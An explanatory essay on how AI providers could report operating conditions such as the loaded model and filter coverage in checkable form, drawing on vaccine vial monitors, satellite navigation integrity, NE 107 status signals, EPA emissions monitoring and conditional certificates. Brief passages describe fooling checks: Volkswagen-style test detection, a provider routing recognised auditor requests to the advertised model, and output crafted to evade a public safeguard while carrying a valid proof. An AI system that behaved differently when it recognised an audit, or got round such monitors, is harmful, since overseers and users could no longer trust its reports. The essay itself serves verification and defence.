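# Reporting an AI system's operating conditions to the people who rely on it

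## What it means to report an AI system's operating conditions

An AI system's operating conditions are the facts about how a company is running it on which its safety depends, such as which model the servers have loaded or whether a content filter is on. Organisations that buy AI as a service usually cannot see these facts. To report them, the company running the model (the provider) sends them to the people who rely on the output, within seconds or minutes and in a form they can check. Health services solved a simpler version of this problem in the 1990s with a label on vaccine vials.

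### A label that records heat

The Pan American Health Organization's *Guidelines for healthcare workers on the proper interpretation of vaccine vial monitors* warns that neither heat nor cold damage to a vaccine produces any visible sign. The nurse who opens a vial did not see how it was stored or shipped. PATH's *Vaccine vial monitors flag heat-damaged vaccine* reports that before vials carried these monitor labels, health workers threw out good vaccine because they suspected overheating, and sometimes gave people damaged vaccine that did not protect them.

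The vaccine vial monitor is a small heat-sensitive square inside a printed ring. The square starts lighter than the ring and darkens as heat accumulates, faster at higher temperatures. A nurse may use the vaccine while the square is lighter than the ring, but must discard the vial once the square matches the ring or is darker. Vaccines differ in how much heat they tolerate, so WHO's *Vaccine Vial Monitor* (2020), the specification that makers of the label must meet, sets several speeds of darkening. At 37 °C, the label for one group of sturdy vaccines reaches the discard point within 30 days, and the label for a fragile group does so within two days. To limit error, the specification requires that, for most types, at least 95% of labels kept at 37 °C have reached the discard point by the end of the set time, and at most 5% of those kept at 35 °C have.

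Much of the label's value comes from being on the vial itself. It tracks that vial through its whole journey, whereas a thermometer shows a refrigerator's temperature only at the moment someone looks. *Tools and approaches to ensure quality of vaccines throughout the cold chain* (Kartoglu and Milstien, 2014) cites a study in which thermometers missed almost all temperature violations while a 30-day electronic logger caught every one. The nurse can also read the label at the point of use by checking whether its square is lighter than the ring around it, which is far easier than judging the square's darkness alone. *What is VVM and how does it work?*, an explainer for health workers, illustrates the difficulty with three squares that differ in darkness by about 5% at most and are very hard to rank by eye. Whoever carried the vial cannot easily improve the result, because WHO requires that the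 colour never return to a lighter shade and that the label resist removal until someone opens the vial.

But the label measures heat exposure, and *The effect of cool water pack preparation on vaccine vial temperatures* notes that it gives no direct information about potency. Validation below 37 °C has been good, but one study found that the label did not track the vaccine's loss of potency at higher temperatures. The square also doesn't respond to cold, as OppiaMobile's training page *Vaccine vial monitors* stresses. This is a serious gap because freezing permanently destroys the potency of hepatitis B vaccine, according to WHO's *Temperature sensitivity of vaccines* (2006), which cites an Indonesian study that found freezing temperatures in 75% of baseline shipments. A vial ruined by freezing can therefore still have a pale square. Heat exposure is a proxy for potency, meaning something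 measurable that stands in for the thing one cares about, and it works only because manufacturers first tested how each vaccine decays and matched the label to it.

### Who runs what, and who can see it

An AI answer also depends on several parties. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of about 9,700 organisations, drawn from more than 13,000 public documents. One organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work. Four roles matter most for reporting operating conditions. A model developer trains the model, a host runs it on servers, an application builder turns it into a product by adding instructions, data and filters, and a final user reads the answer or acts on it. One company often fills several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models, sells access to them and runs a chatbot. Here,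 "provider" means the host, and "downstream users" means both builders and final users, since neither controls how the model runs.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use the example of a customer service chatbot to argue that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. The developer knows the model and its own tests of it, but may not know whether a separate hosting company has compressed the model to save money. The host sees the machines, the loaded files and the traffic, but not a filter that the builder runs elsewhere. The builder sends text to an interface and gets text back; *AI Supply Chains* (2025) observes that builders cannot probe an upstream model as they would one of their own. The final user sees the answer. Publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only partly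 helps, because the software around an open model can stay hidden.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on August 5, 2025 and initially sent 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The peak was 0.18% for requests made through Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% through Google's. Follow-up requests tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations had missed the problem, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

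The second episode concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three separate product changes caused the problems. One of them, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that users were trading benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. Anthropic said its own internal tests did not reproduce the problem at first. Neither the model's weights nor the interface that other companies build on had changed, so a report stating only that the advertised model was loaded would have been true throughout those six weeks. Anyone designing a report has to ask which settings users rely on besides the model's identity.

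### Three statements that are easy to confuse

"The filter was on" describes a condition, "the system was safe" describes how the whole system behaves under that condition, and "this answer is correct" describes a single output. Each of these can be true while the next is false. Likewise, the vial's heat exposure can stay under the limit even though the vaccine is not potent, and a potent vaccine can fail to make a particular child immune.

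Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a system that lets the developer of an AI agent prove that a named safeguard ran before a response went out. A safeguard, or guardrail, is a component that checks or restricts a model's inputs or outputs. Unsafe responses can still carry a valid proof. In their test, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe material, and the other 46% would have passed with a valid proof that the filter had run. They also tried a fact-checking tool, and about a quarter of what it labelled factual was not. A dishonest developer can do worse by crafting output that evades the safeguard, whose code is public. Their example is a financial news agent that presents false advice with a genuine proof.

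A condition can fail without causing harm, too. A filter can be off for an hour in which nobody asks anything dangerous, and the wrong model can give the right answer. So a failed condition is a reason to stop relying on the system, or to check its output some other way, but it isn't evidence that harm occurred. To conclude that the system was safe because a condition held, somebody must have already tested this model with this filter and these settings and found the result acceptable, much as vaccine makers test their products in the laboratory. A report lets the user apply that earlier finding to the present. If the testing was poor, the report is a weak basis for relying on the system.

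### What users get today

Four kinds of disclosure already exist. The table sets them beside the vial monitor.

| | Current? | Specific to one request? | Checkable by the recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | No, it describes the model at release | No | Rarely |
| Status page | Often late | No | No |
| Audit certificate | Only for the version audited | No | The auditor's approval, yes; the running system, no |
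| Provider's log | Yes | Yes | No, the provider keeps it |
| Vaccine vial monitor | Yes | Yes, to one vial | Yes, by eye |

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model, its tests and its limits. Developers have been publishing less of this kind of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tend to publish evaluations, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them.

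Status pages are meant to report current conditions. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a notice dated August 29, 2025 about lower quality in Claude Opus 4.1 for "some requests" between August 25 and 28. A customer who read the notice learned a day after the fault had ended that some answers might be bad, but could not tell from it which ones.

*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, adopts a definition of certification in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria fixed in advance. NTIA also cites the objection that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves afterwards. A certificate is useful as a record of earlier testing that a report can refer to, but it doesn't show on its own whether the provider still runs the system that the auditor examined.

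Logs come closest to what a downstream user needs. A provider can record which server, model and settings handled each request. Anthropic presumably used such records when it later stated the share of requests misrouted on each platform. Customers got those figures on September 17, six weeks after the error began, and had to take them on trust because outsiders have no way to check a provider's logs. *Verifiable Claim for AI System Artifacts*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, defines a verifiable claim as a statement about an AI system that is backed by a verification mechanism. Such mechanisms usually include hashes, digital signatures and attestation.

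### Hash, signature and attestation

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Suppose a provider has promised a hospital that its chat service runs with a settings file containing the line "dosage filter: on", and that the file's hash is 7b2e (real codes are much longer). If someone changes "on" to "off", the hash becomes, say, c914. The hospital can detect the change without having the file, as long as it knows to expect 7b2e. This expected code, called the reference value, is useful only if the hospital, or an auditor it trusts, has examined the file behind it.

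A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching key that the signer publishes. When the provider signs "settings file 7b2e, 3 March, 14:05", the hospital knows where the statement came from and can hold the provider to it later. The statement could still be false, because the provider could sign it while running file c914, by mistake or on purpose.

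An attestation is a signed statement of which software is running on a machine, and the provider does not control the signing. The statement usually comes from a hardware component such as a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and signs with a key the owner cannot use. In the form that Jin and colleagues describe, the statement contains a hash of the program and a second hash calculated from the question and answer together. The hospital checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker or cloud company, that the program's hash equals the reference value, and that the second hash matches the exchange it had, which rules out a statement copied from another conversation. The attestation covers the dosage filter only if the hardware also measures the settings file. The hospital still has to trust the company that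 vouches for the hardware.

### Why verification is still an open problem

Although these parts are available, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists reports of this kind among the field's unsolved questions. The paper distinguishes assessment, which finds out what a system is like, from verification, which checks whether the system meets a specific requirement. Two of its questions directly concern operating conditions: how to confirm that the deployed model is the version an auditor examined, and how to confirm at deployment that safety measures are in place.

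One proposal sketches a two-stage way to check whether an AI system has changed since it was audited. First, a developer loads the whole pipeline, meaning the model and the steps before and after it, into isolated hardware, where an auditor studies it. The hardware then issues a certificate identifying the exact pipeline, which goes into a public registry. Later, a user requests a certificate with every answer and compares it with the registered one. If anyone has changed the pipeline since the audit, the two do not match.

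Reuel and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Providers may change their systems more often than auditors can examine them, in which case many mismatches would reflect only ordinary updates. Running every evaluation and every answer in isolated hardware adds so much computation that Reuel and colleagues expect the method to suit only a few critical systems. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation ran as claimed without revealing the model, are too slow for large models. It is also unclear how well the arrangement would stop an auditor from stealing the weights.

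Some progress has since been made on their second question. Jin and colleagues built a system that shows that a particular safeguard program ran. In their experiments, however, the agent's model and the filter's model both ran outside the isolated hardware and were accessed through other companies' interfaces, so the user had to decide whether to trust those companies.

Users also need to learn the result of a check with almost no effort, a difficulty that has little to do with cryptography. Reuel and colleagues point to the warning a browser shows when a website lacks a valid certificate. Experience with the vial monitor suggests they are right to worry about this. *Gaps in vaccine management practices during vaccination outreach sessions in rural settings*, a study in southwestern Uganda, found that staff at 8 of 16 health facilities did not check the monitor while preparing for outreach,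 and that most health workers reported not knowing how to read it. Comparing two hashes is harder for a person than comparing a square with a ring, so software will have to do it for users, and somebody has to decide beforehand what that software does when the hashes differ.

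## How satellite navigation, process plants and power stations report operating conditions

A pilot descending through cloud on satellite guidance cannot see whether the displayed position is right, so the receiver calculates how large the error could be and withdraws the guidance if that error is too large for a landing. Other industries have faced related problems. Chemical plants needed a way to mark unreliable readings, the regulator of American power stations had to decide what figure to enter when a monitor stops working, and makers of farm machinery wanted to know whether a tractor and a baler from different firms were safe to use together.

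### A bound on the error and a deadline for the alert

GPS alone can give a wrong position without any warning. The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* lists five faults in the satellites' clocks or orbit data from 2008 to the mid-2010s. One clock jumped by the equivalent of 20 metres, and two drifted by about a metre a minute for roughly an hour. Two other satellites broadcast wrong orbits, one off by about 10 metres and the other by more than 400.

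A satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS) detects such faults from the ground. WAAS, which covers North America, has 38 stations whose positions surveyors have measured precisely, so the system can compare what the satellite signals imply with where the antennas really are. Every second the stations send their measurements to master stations, where one processor calculates a correction for each satellite. A separate safety processor screens the raw data again, sets a bound on how wrong each correction could still be, and selects what to broadcast. It also checks whether the bounds cover the actual position error at every ground station, and if they don't, it can widen them or mark a satellite as unusable.

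The aircraft's receiver combines these bounds with the positions of the satellites to calculate a protection level, a distance that the true position error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, which is the largest error the manoeuvre can tolerate, the receiver stops offering guidance for that manoeuvre.

An LPV-200 approach brings an aircraft down to 200 feet (about 60 metres) above the ground, where the pilot must see the runway or climb away. Its vertical alert limit is 35 metres. Its time to alert, the longest allowed delay between the error bound becoming unreliable and the user learning of it, is six seconds. Those six seconds must cover every step, including measurements that arrive once a second, a ground network delay of up to 50 milliseconds, and a one-second broadcast for each message. Integrity risk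 is the probability that the error exceeds the limit and no alert arrives in time. International standards allow a risk of 2 in 10 million per approach for LPV-200, and GPS World gives the same figure for equivalent landings guided from a ground station at the airport.

Suppose the receiver calculates a vertical protection level of 28 metres. That is below the 35-metre limit, so the pilot may continue. Then a satellite drops out of view, the remaining ones are less well spread across the sky, and the protection level rises to 41 metres. The receiver withdraws the guidance even if the true error is only 3 metres, because it cannot measure the true error and can only calculate how large an error it cannot rule out. The true error is nearly always small. With WAAS, vertical errors typically stay below 1.2 metres 95% of the time. It would be dangerous if the protection level were 28 metres and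 the true error were 50, because the pilot would see nothing wrong. The integrity risk limits how often that may happen.

A designer could meet any integrity requirement by setting protection levels too high to permit landings, so aviation authorities also track how often the service is usable. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates protection levels on a one-degree grid and found that on 8 January 2014 LPV-200 was available at least 95% of the time over the whole contiguous United States and about 95% of the covered area of Alaska. It also publishes a live map of the vertical protection level, FAA's *WAAS LPV*. The system's operator supplies the protection level, and users compare it with the limit for their task. A level of 41 metres rules out an LPV-200 approach, but an aircraft cruising between cities can tolerate an error of several kilometres.

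An older method, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), needs no ground network. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A fifth satellite provides a spare measurement, and if the five measurements are inconsistent, at least one is wrong. With six, the receiver can usually identify the faulty one and exclude it. The user therefore doesn't depend on anyone's report, but the method works badly when several satellites are wrong in a consistent way. According to the SBAS chapter, GPS has never broadcast faulty clock and orbit data for several satellites at once, but Russia's GLONASS has.

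Both methods target accidental faults. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* considers an attacker who forges correction messages and can choose the size and direction of each satellite's error so that all the errors push the position the same way. A bound calculated for rare, unrelated faults might not cover the resulting position error. The system also does not check the receiver. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets its signal requirements assuming that the receiver has no faults, so the manufacturer has to demonstrate the receiver's reliability separately. Software that checks an AI provider's reports would need similar testing.

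### A status beside every reading

A chemical plant may have thousands of instruments, and each can fail in dozens of ways that only its manufacturer understands. But the operator in the control room mostly needs to know whether to believe the number on the screen. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation technology in process plants, therefore recommends in NE 107 that each instrument's self-diagnosis be reduced to four status signals, plus a normal state.

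The meanings in the table come from the OPC Foundation's *DeviceHealth property*, part of an industry standard for exchanging machine data. The examples come partly from *NAMUR NE 107*, a page by the instrument maker Endress+Hauser. The last column follows the OPC Foundation's *Condensed Status restricted to NE 107*, which translates each signal into a label that other software can act on.

| Signal | Meaning | Example | Label on the reading |
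|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The device or something attached to it has malfunctioned | A broken sensor | Bad |
| Function check | Someone is working on the device, so the reading is temporarily invalid | A technician has typed in a substitute value | Bad |
| Out of specification | The device is outside its permitted range, or its self-diagnosis has found a deviation | The surroundings are hotter than the device allows | Uncertain |
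| Maintenance required | The reading is valid, but the device will need attention | A pH sensor is near the end of its life | Good |

The signals describe the condition of the instrument and do not show whether the plant is in trouble. A tank can be dangerously full while its level sensor works perfectly, and a reassuring reading of 4.2 metres cannot be trusted if the sensor has failed. If a single red light covered both problems, the operator would not know whether to drain the tank or call a technician. NE 107 also distinguishes a broken device from one deliberately taken out of normal use, and the OPC translation adds a separate flag for simulated values so that test data are not mistaken for measurements.

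A device can have several problems at once, so the 2017 edition ranks the signals, according to NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised*, and calls for status changes to be indicated immediately. Endress+Hauser ranks failure first and function check second. Process Technology Online's *More efficient maintenance of field devices* lists the matching colours, from green for normal operation to red for failure. The detailed diagnosis remains available to maintenance staff, who have more use for it than the operator does.

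### Faults that the instrument cannot find in itself

A device generates its own status signal, so a sensor that has frozen at a plausible value may still indicate that it is working. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, therefore distinguishes dangerous failures that automatic checks detect from those that stay hidden. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the checks detect. The hidden ones stay undetected until a proof test, in which a technician exercises the device, for example by applying a known pressure to a sensor and seeing whether the shutdown valve closes.

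Take a pressure sensor that suffers on average 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, about one every 114 years. Its diagnostic coverage is 90%, and a technician tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The rate of hidden failures is then

(1 − 0.9) × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

A hidden failure is equally likely to occur at any point in the year, so on average it lasts half a year before the test reveals it. The average probability that the sensor is in a failed state that nobody has noticed is therefore

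10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴.

This is just under four hours a year. The other 90% of failures add little, because they are detected at once. If each repair takes eight hours, they contribute 9 × 10⁻⁷ × 8, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

The result depends heavily on the two inputs. Without any diagnostics it would be ten times higher, at 4.4 × 10⁻³, while monthly proof tests would reduce it to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the checks actually detect only 60% of dangerous failures, the result is about 1.8 × 10⁻³, four times the calculated value. That would move the sensor from the standard's safety integrity level 3 (10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³) to the weaker level 2.

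The calculation also assumes that the proof test finds every failure the automatic checks missed. Suppose it finds only 80% of them, and the rest persist until the plant replaces the sensor after ten years. The 80% contribute 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the risk. The remaining 20% contribute 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, most of the total, because they have a decade to accumulate.

Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, which the company's evaluations missed, resembles a hidden failure of this kind. A provider that reports "all checks passed" tells its users little unless it also states what share of known faults those checks detect, which it can measure by introducing faults on purpose. The formula transfers less well because it describes hardware that wears out or breaks at random at a steady rate, whereas a software fault is present from installation and affects every machine with that version. IEC 61508 addresses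 such faults through rules on how engineers design and test software, and does not assign them a failure rate.

### What to enter when the data stop

Power station operators have a financial reason to report low emissions. Under the Acid Rain Program of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a plant must give up one tradable allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. The programme's monitoring rules, known as Part 75, date from January 1993, and EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) notes that later emissions trading programmes adopted them. Most plants comply by measuring the gas continuously with instruments in the smokestack. Gas-fired plants emit little sulphur dioxide and can calculate it from their fuel, so coverage is best judged by the share of emissions measured. In 2023, only 16.4% of the generating units under one programme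 had continuous monitors for sulphur dioxide, but those monitors measured 99% of the emissions, according to EPA's *Progress Report* (2024).

The plant operator runs the monitors, so the rules concentrate on testing them. J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Part 75* (2023), a reprint of the testing rules, requires a daily calibration in which the monitor measures a gas of known concentration. A pass validates the data for 26 hours, a day plus two hours' grace. If the operator does not repeat the test in time, the data become invalid even if the monitor is working properly. If the error exceeds 5% of the instrument's range, a sulphur dioxide monitor is generally "out of control" and the operator may not report its readings until it passes again. Every quarter the operator must also test the monitor at three concentrations. The reference gas must come from a production site that takes part in a verification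 programme, or from cylinders that an independent laboratory has analysed.

Once or twice a year, a qualified team brings separate equipment to the stack and measures the same gas at the same time as the plant's monitor. The monitor passes if the average difference between the two sets of readings, plus a margin for statistical uncertainty, is no more than 10% of the team's measurement (EPA, 2022). A result of 7.5% or better lets the operator test once a year instead of twice. In 2021 the median result for sulphur dioxide monitors was 3.5%. If the test shows that a monitor reads low, the operator may have to multiply all later readings by a correction factor until the next test, but there is no matching reduction for a monitor that reads high.

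An operator may attempt the audit as often as it likes, but the rules discourage it from repeating the audit until it passes by luck. A failed attempt generally invalidates the data from that hour on, and the operator must report it to EPA. The operator must also keep a log at the plant of all attempts, including trial runs. Nobody may adjust the monitor during the audit beyond routine daily calibration.

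Data still go missing, and an operator whose plant has high emissions that day might welcome a broken monitor. Part 75 removes this temptation by requiring a number for every hour, including hours with missing data. For short gaps at a plant with a good monitoring record, the substitute number is a fair estimate. As the record worsens, the number becomes less favourable to the operator. The table shows the steps for sulphur dioxide in the current rule, eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, with values for an invented plant that normally emits about 200 parts per million.

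| Share of operating hours with valid data | Length of the gap | Value entered for each missing hour | Invented plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after | 200 |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher | 260 |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after | 200 |
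| 90% to below 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher | 290 |
| 80% to below 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | 400 |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could potentially produce | 2,000 |

At the bottom step, the invented plant must give up ten times its normal number of allowances for each missing hour. eCFR's *§ 75.32 Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* normally calculates the share of valid data over the last 8,760 operating hours, which is a full year for a plant that never stops. About 18 days of missing data in that period put an operator below 95%, and it may need a long run of good hours to recover. The rule is milder for a plant that can prove its pollution controls were working during the gap, so evidence about one operating condition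 partly makes up for missing evidence about another. If such a plant's share of valid data is below 80%, for example, it may base its figure for the missing hours on what it emits with the controls on.

EPA's *Monitoring Insights* (2021) reports that only 0.6% of operating hours between 2015 and 2019 had missing or invalid data, and that by the end of 2020 the median sulphur dioxide monitor had valid data for 99.8% of operating hours. According to the report, operators have an incentive to keep this share high because substitute values tend to overstate emissions. These figures do not isolate the effect of that penalty, since mature equipment and EPA's data audits may also contribute. But *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, 2016), written by EPA staff, lists automatic penalties and a complete data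 record among the elements on which the agency built the programme.

In spring 2020 the pandemic kept many test teams out of power stations. Without those tests, the normal rules would have required operators to replace good measurements from working monitors with inflated values. EPA's *Frequent Questions About Quality-Assurance Requirements During the COVID-19 National Emergency* describes a temporary exception that let operators keep reporting measured values if they marked each affected hour with code 54 and notified EPA of the delay. EPA planned to publish a list of these facilities. Data users could then distinguish between measurements from tested monitors, measurements from untested monitors, and substitute values.

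Under Part 75, operators record emissions every hour but report them to EPA at the end of each quarter. That is fast enough for settling allowances but too slow for a hospital deciding whether to rely on an AI system's answer.

### The cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show what can happen when regulators test a product only under conditions that its maker can predict. For certification in the United States, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds. The EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015 describes software that used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. During a test, the emissions controls worked fully. On the road, the software made them less effective, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted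 level, depending on how the car was driven. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2013, though they were not looking for fraud. They fitted three diesel cars with portable analysers and drove them on ordinary roads. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit. The laboratory tests had accurately measured the cars' emissions under test conditions, but regulators had also taken the results as evidence of emissions on the road.

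The power station audit is harder to cheat in this way. It compares two instruments that measure the same gas, so an operator gains nothing by burning cleaner coal on the day of the audit, and the plant's own monitor keeps recording after the auditors leave. The operator could still set the monitor to read correctly during the audit and low afterwards. Daily calibration and the duty to record every adjustment that affects the readings make this harder, but an operator determined to cheat also controls much of that evidence. Similarly, an AI provider that can recognise an auditor's requests can send them to the advertised model and everyone else's to a cheaper one.

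### Guarantees that depend on another machine

A modern baler can control the speed of the tractor pulling it so that hay enters at a steady rate. Whether this is safe depends on both machines, and their makers cannot test every combination farmers might use. *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (Schneider and Trapp, 2013) proposes conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for such cases.

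A ConSert contains several possible guarantees, each with the conditions under which it holds, whereas an ordinary certificate states that a product is safe under fixed assumptions. A condition can be a demand (a guarantee that another machine must supply) or runtime evidence (something a machine can check for itself during operation). Safety engineers work out and approve which conditions each guarantee depends on before the product goes on sale. In the field, software only has to evaluate a formula of ANDs and ORs, which takes very little computing power and no human judgement.

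Suppose the baler's certificate offers two guarantees. The stronger one covers automatic speed control and requires that the tractor carry out speed commands reliably and that the baler's own crop sensor be working. The weaker one covers showing the driver a recommended speed and has no conditions. The tractor's certificate guarantees reliable speed control only while someone is in the driver's seat. When the farmer connects the two machines, they exchange certificates. The seat sensor detects a driver, so the tractor's guarantee holds, and the crop sensor is working, so the baler may control the speed. If the driver climbs down, the tractor's guarantee and the baler's stronger guarantee both lapse, and the system falls back to the baler's weaker guarantee.

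The method accounts only for hazards the engineers anticipated. If uneven ground makes automatic control dangerous and no certificate mentions it, the formula will still give a favourable result. Both makers must also define terms such as "reliable" in the same way. The formula does not check whether incoming guarantees are true, so if the tractor's certificate is false or its seat sensor has failed, the baler will reach the wrong conclusion even though its calculation is correct.

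### What carries over to AI services

The chain of developer, host and application builder is much like the tractor and the baler. A builder could guarantee its customers "medical answers filtered and produced by the model we tested" on condition that its own filter is running and that the host guarantees a particular model file at full precision. If the host switches to a compressed version, the host's guarantee lapses and so does the builder's, even if the builder has not noticed the change or told its customers.

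As in satellite navigation, an AI provider can report operating conditions and leave each user to decide whether they are good enough. For example, it can report that a filter ran on at least 99.2% of requests in the past hour. A hospital might require 99.9% and a games company 95%, and each can have its own software compare the reported figure with its requirement. A service that makes payments automatically will also need a shorter time to alert than one that drafts a weekly newsletter.

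AI services could treat missing data the way Part 75 does. A status page that nobody updates stays green, whereas a power station's data become invalid unless a test has renewed them within the past 26 hours. An AI report could likewise carry an expiry time, after which the user's software treats the condition as failed. If the record of filter coverage has a gap, the cautious choice is to count the filter as off for that period. Providers would then have a reason to keep the record complete, as long as the substitute value disadvantages them.

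These methods assume a physical quantity with an agreed reference, which may not exist for AI systems. A laboratory can certify how much sulphur dioxide a gas cylinder contains, and surveyors can establish where an antenna stands, so every monitor can be compared with the same standard. Makers of vaccine vial monitors can likewise check them in a bath at exactly 37 °C.

Some AI conditions have a reference that is at least as good. The hash of a model file either matches the reference value or does not, and it never drifts. A provider can also count how often a filter ran. But a measure of how well the filter works depends on the test material. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of one collection of unsafe material in Jin and colleagues' test, and another collection would give a different number. Reasonable people also disagree about whether a given request is harmful, and no laboratory can settle the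 matter as it would for a gas.

When an operator adjusts a monitor until it reads the calibration gas correctly, the monitor usually becomes more accurate in the stack too, because sulphur dioxide is the same substance in both places. But a filter that a provider has adjusted until it catches every item in a test collection may be little better at handling new requests, which can differ from those items.

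*Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for documenting and monitoring AI models that work with sensor data, and tries it on a model that forecasts penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation tank. The template records the conditions in which the model should perform well, for example as limits for each sensor, so that monitoring can detect when incoming data fall outside them. This is close to the "out of specification" signal of NE 107. Staff at a real tank could also measure the penicillin in a sample to see how far off the forecast was, but a chatbot's users can rarely make a comparable check. A chatbot's range of conditions is also harder to define, because people can type anything and there are no sensors to set limits for. Even for industrial models, Windmann and colleagues consider trustworthiness difficult to measure,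 because many established software safety methods do not work on complex models that learn from data.

The older practices also rely on the recent past resembling the present. A power station can reasonably estimate a missing hour from its last 720 valid hours because the boiler and the fuel have usually changed little. An AI provider can replace the model overnight, and last month's measurements then describe a different system. Averages can mislead even without an update. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests to one model, a test on a hundred randomly chosen requests would have had about a 45% chance of including none of them. Providers therefore need to state which version and which requests a measurement covers, and they can do this only if someone has first defined the condition precisely.

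## Choosing the conditions and stating them so they can be checked

Most of an AI system's many settings make no difference to whether people can rely on it. The ones worth reporting are those that the argument for using the system depends on. Engineers set out that argument in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks safety cases down into claims, evidence, and arguments connecting the two. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, gives every system the same top claim, that it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". Finding the operating conditions means working out what that scope has to include.

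### From a claim to a threshold

This example and its numbers are invented. A clinic receives about 200 letters a day from hospitals. It pays a software firm for a tool that summarises each letter, and the firm built the tool on a language model that another company hosts. The model's input is the letter and the patient's current list of medicines. A filter then compares the medicines and doses in the summary with those in the letter and holds back any summary that doesn't match. A clinician reads the remaining summaries before filing them in patients' records.

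The clinic will accept a wrong or missing medicine in at most 1.1 of every 1,000 filed summaries. Three claims support its use of the tool: the model makes such an error in 20 of every 1,000 letters, the filter stops 90% of those errors, and clinicians spot half of the remaining two. That leaves one error per 1,000, just inside the limit.

The clinic turns each of these claims into conditions by asking what must be true today for the test result to still apply. The figure of 20 in 1,000 came from a particular model with particular instructions and particular kinds of letter. The 90% applies only to summaries the filter ran on, and the clinicians' share counts only if they read the summaries.

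The same figures give a threshold. If the filter runs on a share *c* of the summaries, the number of errors per 1,000 is

(20 × (1 − c) + 2 × c) × 0.5 = 10 − 9c.

With the filter off, the clinic files ten faulty summaries per 1,000. At 95% coverage it files 1.45, which is above its limit of 1.1. It needs coverage of at least 98.9% to stay within that limit, so it asks for 99%.

That uses up nearly all of the margin. If the filter runs on every summary but clinicians read only 90% of them, the result is again 1.1, which is acceptable. But if the filter runs on 99% and clinicians read 90%, the result is 1.2, which is too high, even though each figure was acceptable on its own. The clinic therefore has to set its thresholds together, and it decides to have clinicians read every summary. The calculation also assumes that clinicians spot half the errors of every kind. This may be optimistic, because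 a wrong dose that looks plausible could get past both the filter and a tired reader.

### The five parts of a condition

"Filters are active" would be true even if only one filter were running on one server. A version the clinic could check is "Version 3 of the dose filter ran on at least 99% of the summaries produced for this clinic each day, including second attempts."

| Part | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
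|---|---|---|
| Subject | Version 3 of the dose filter | The firm could switch to a weaker filter |
| Quantity | Share of summaries on which it ran | "Active" might mean only that the program had started |
| Threshold | At least 99% | The clinic doesn't know when to stop relying on the tool |
| Time window | Each day | A good month can hide a bad afternoon |
| Scope | All summaries for this clinic, including second attempts | Good results for other customers can hide failures here |

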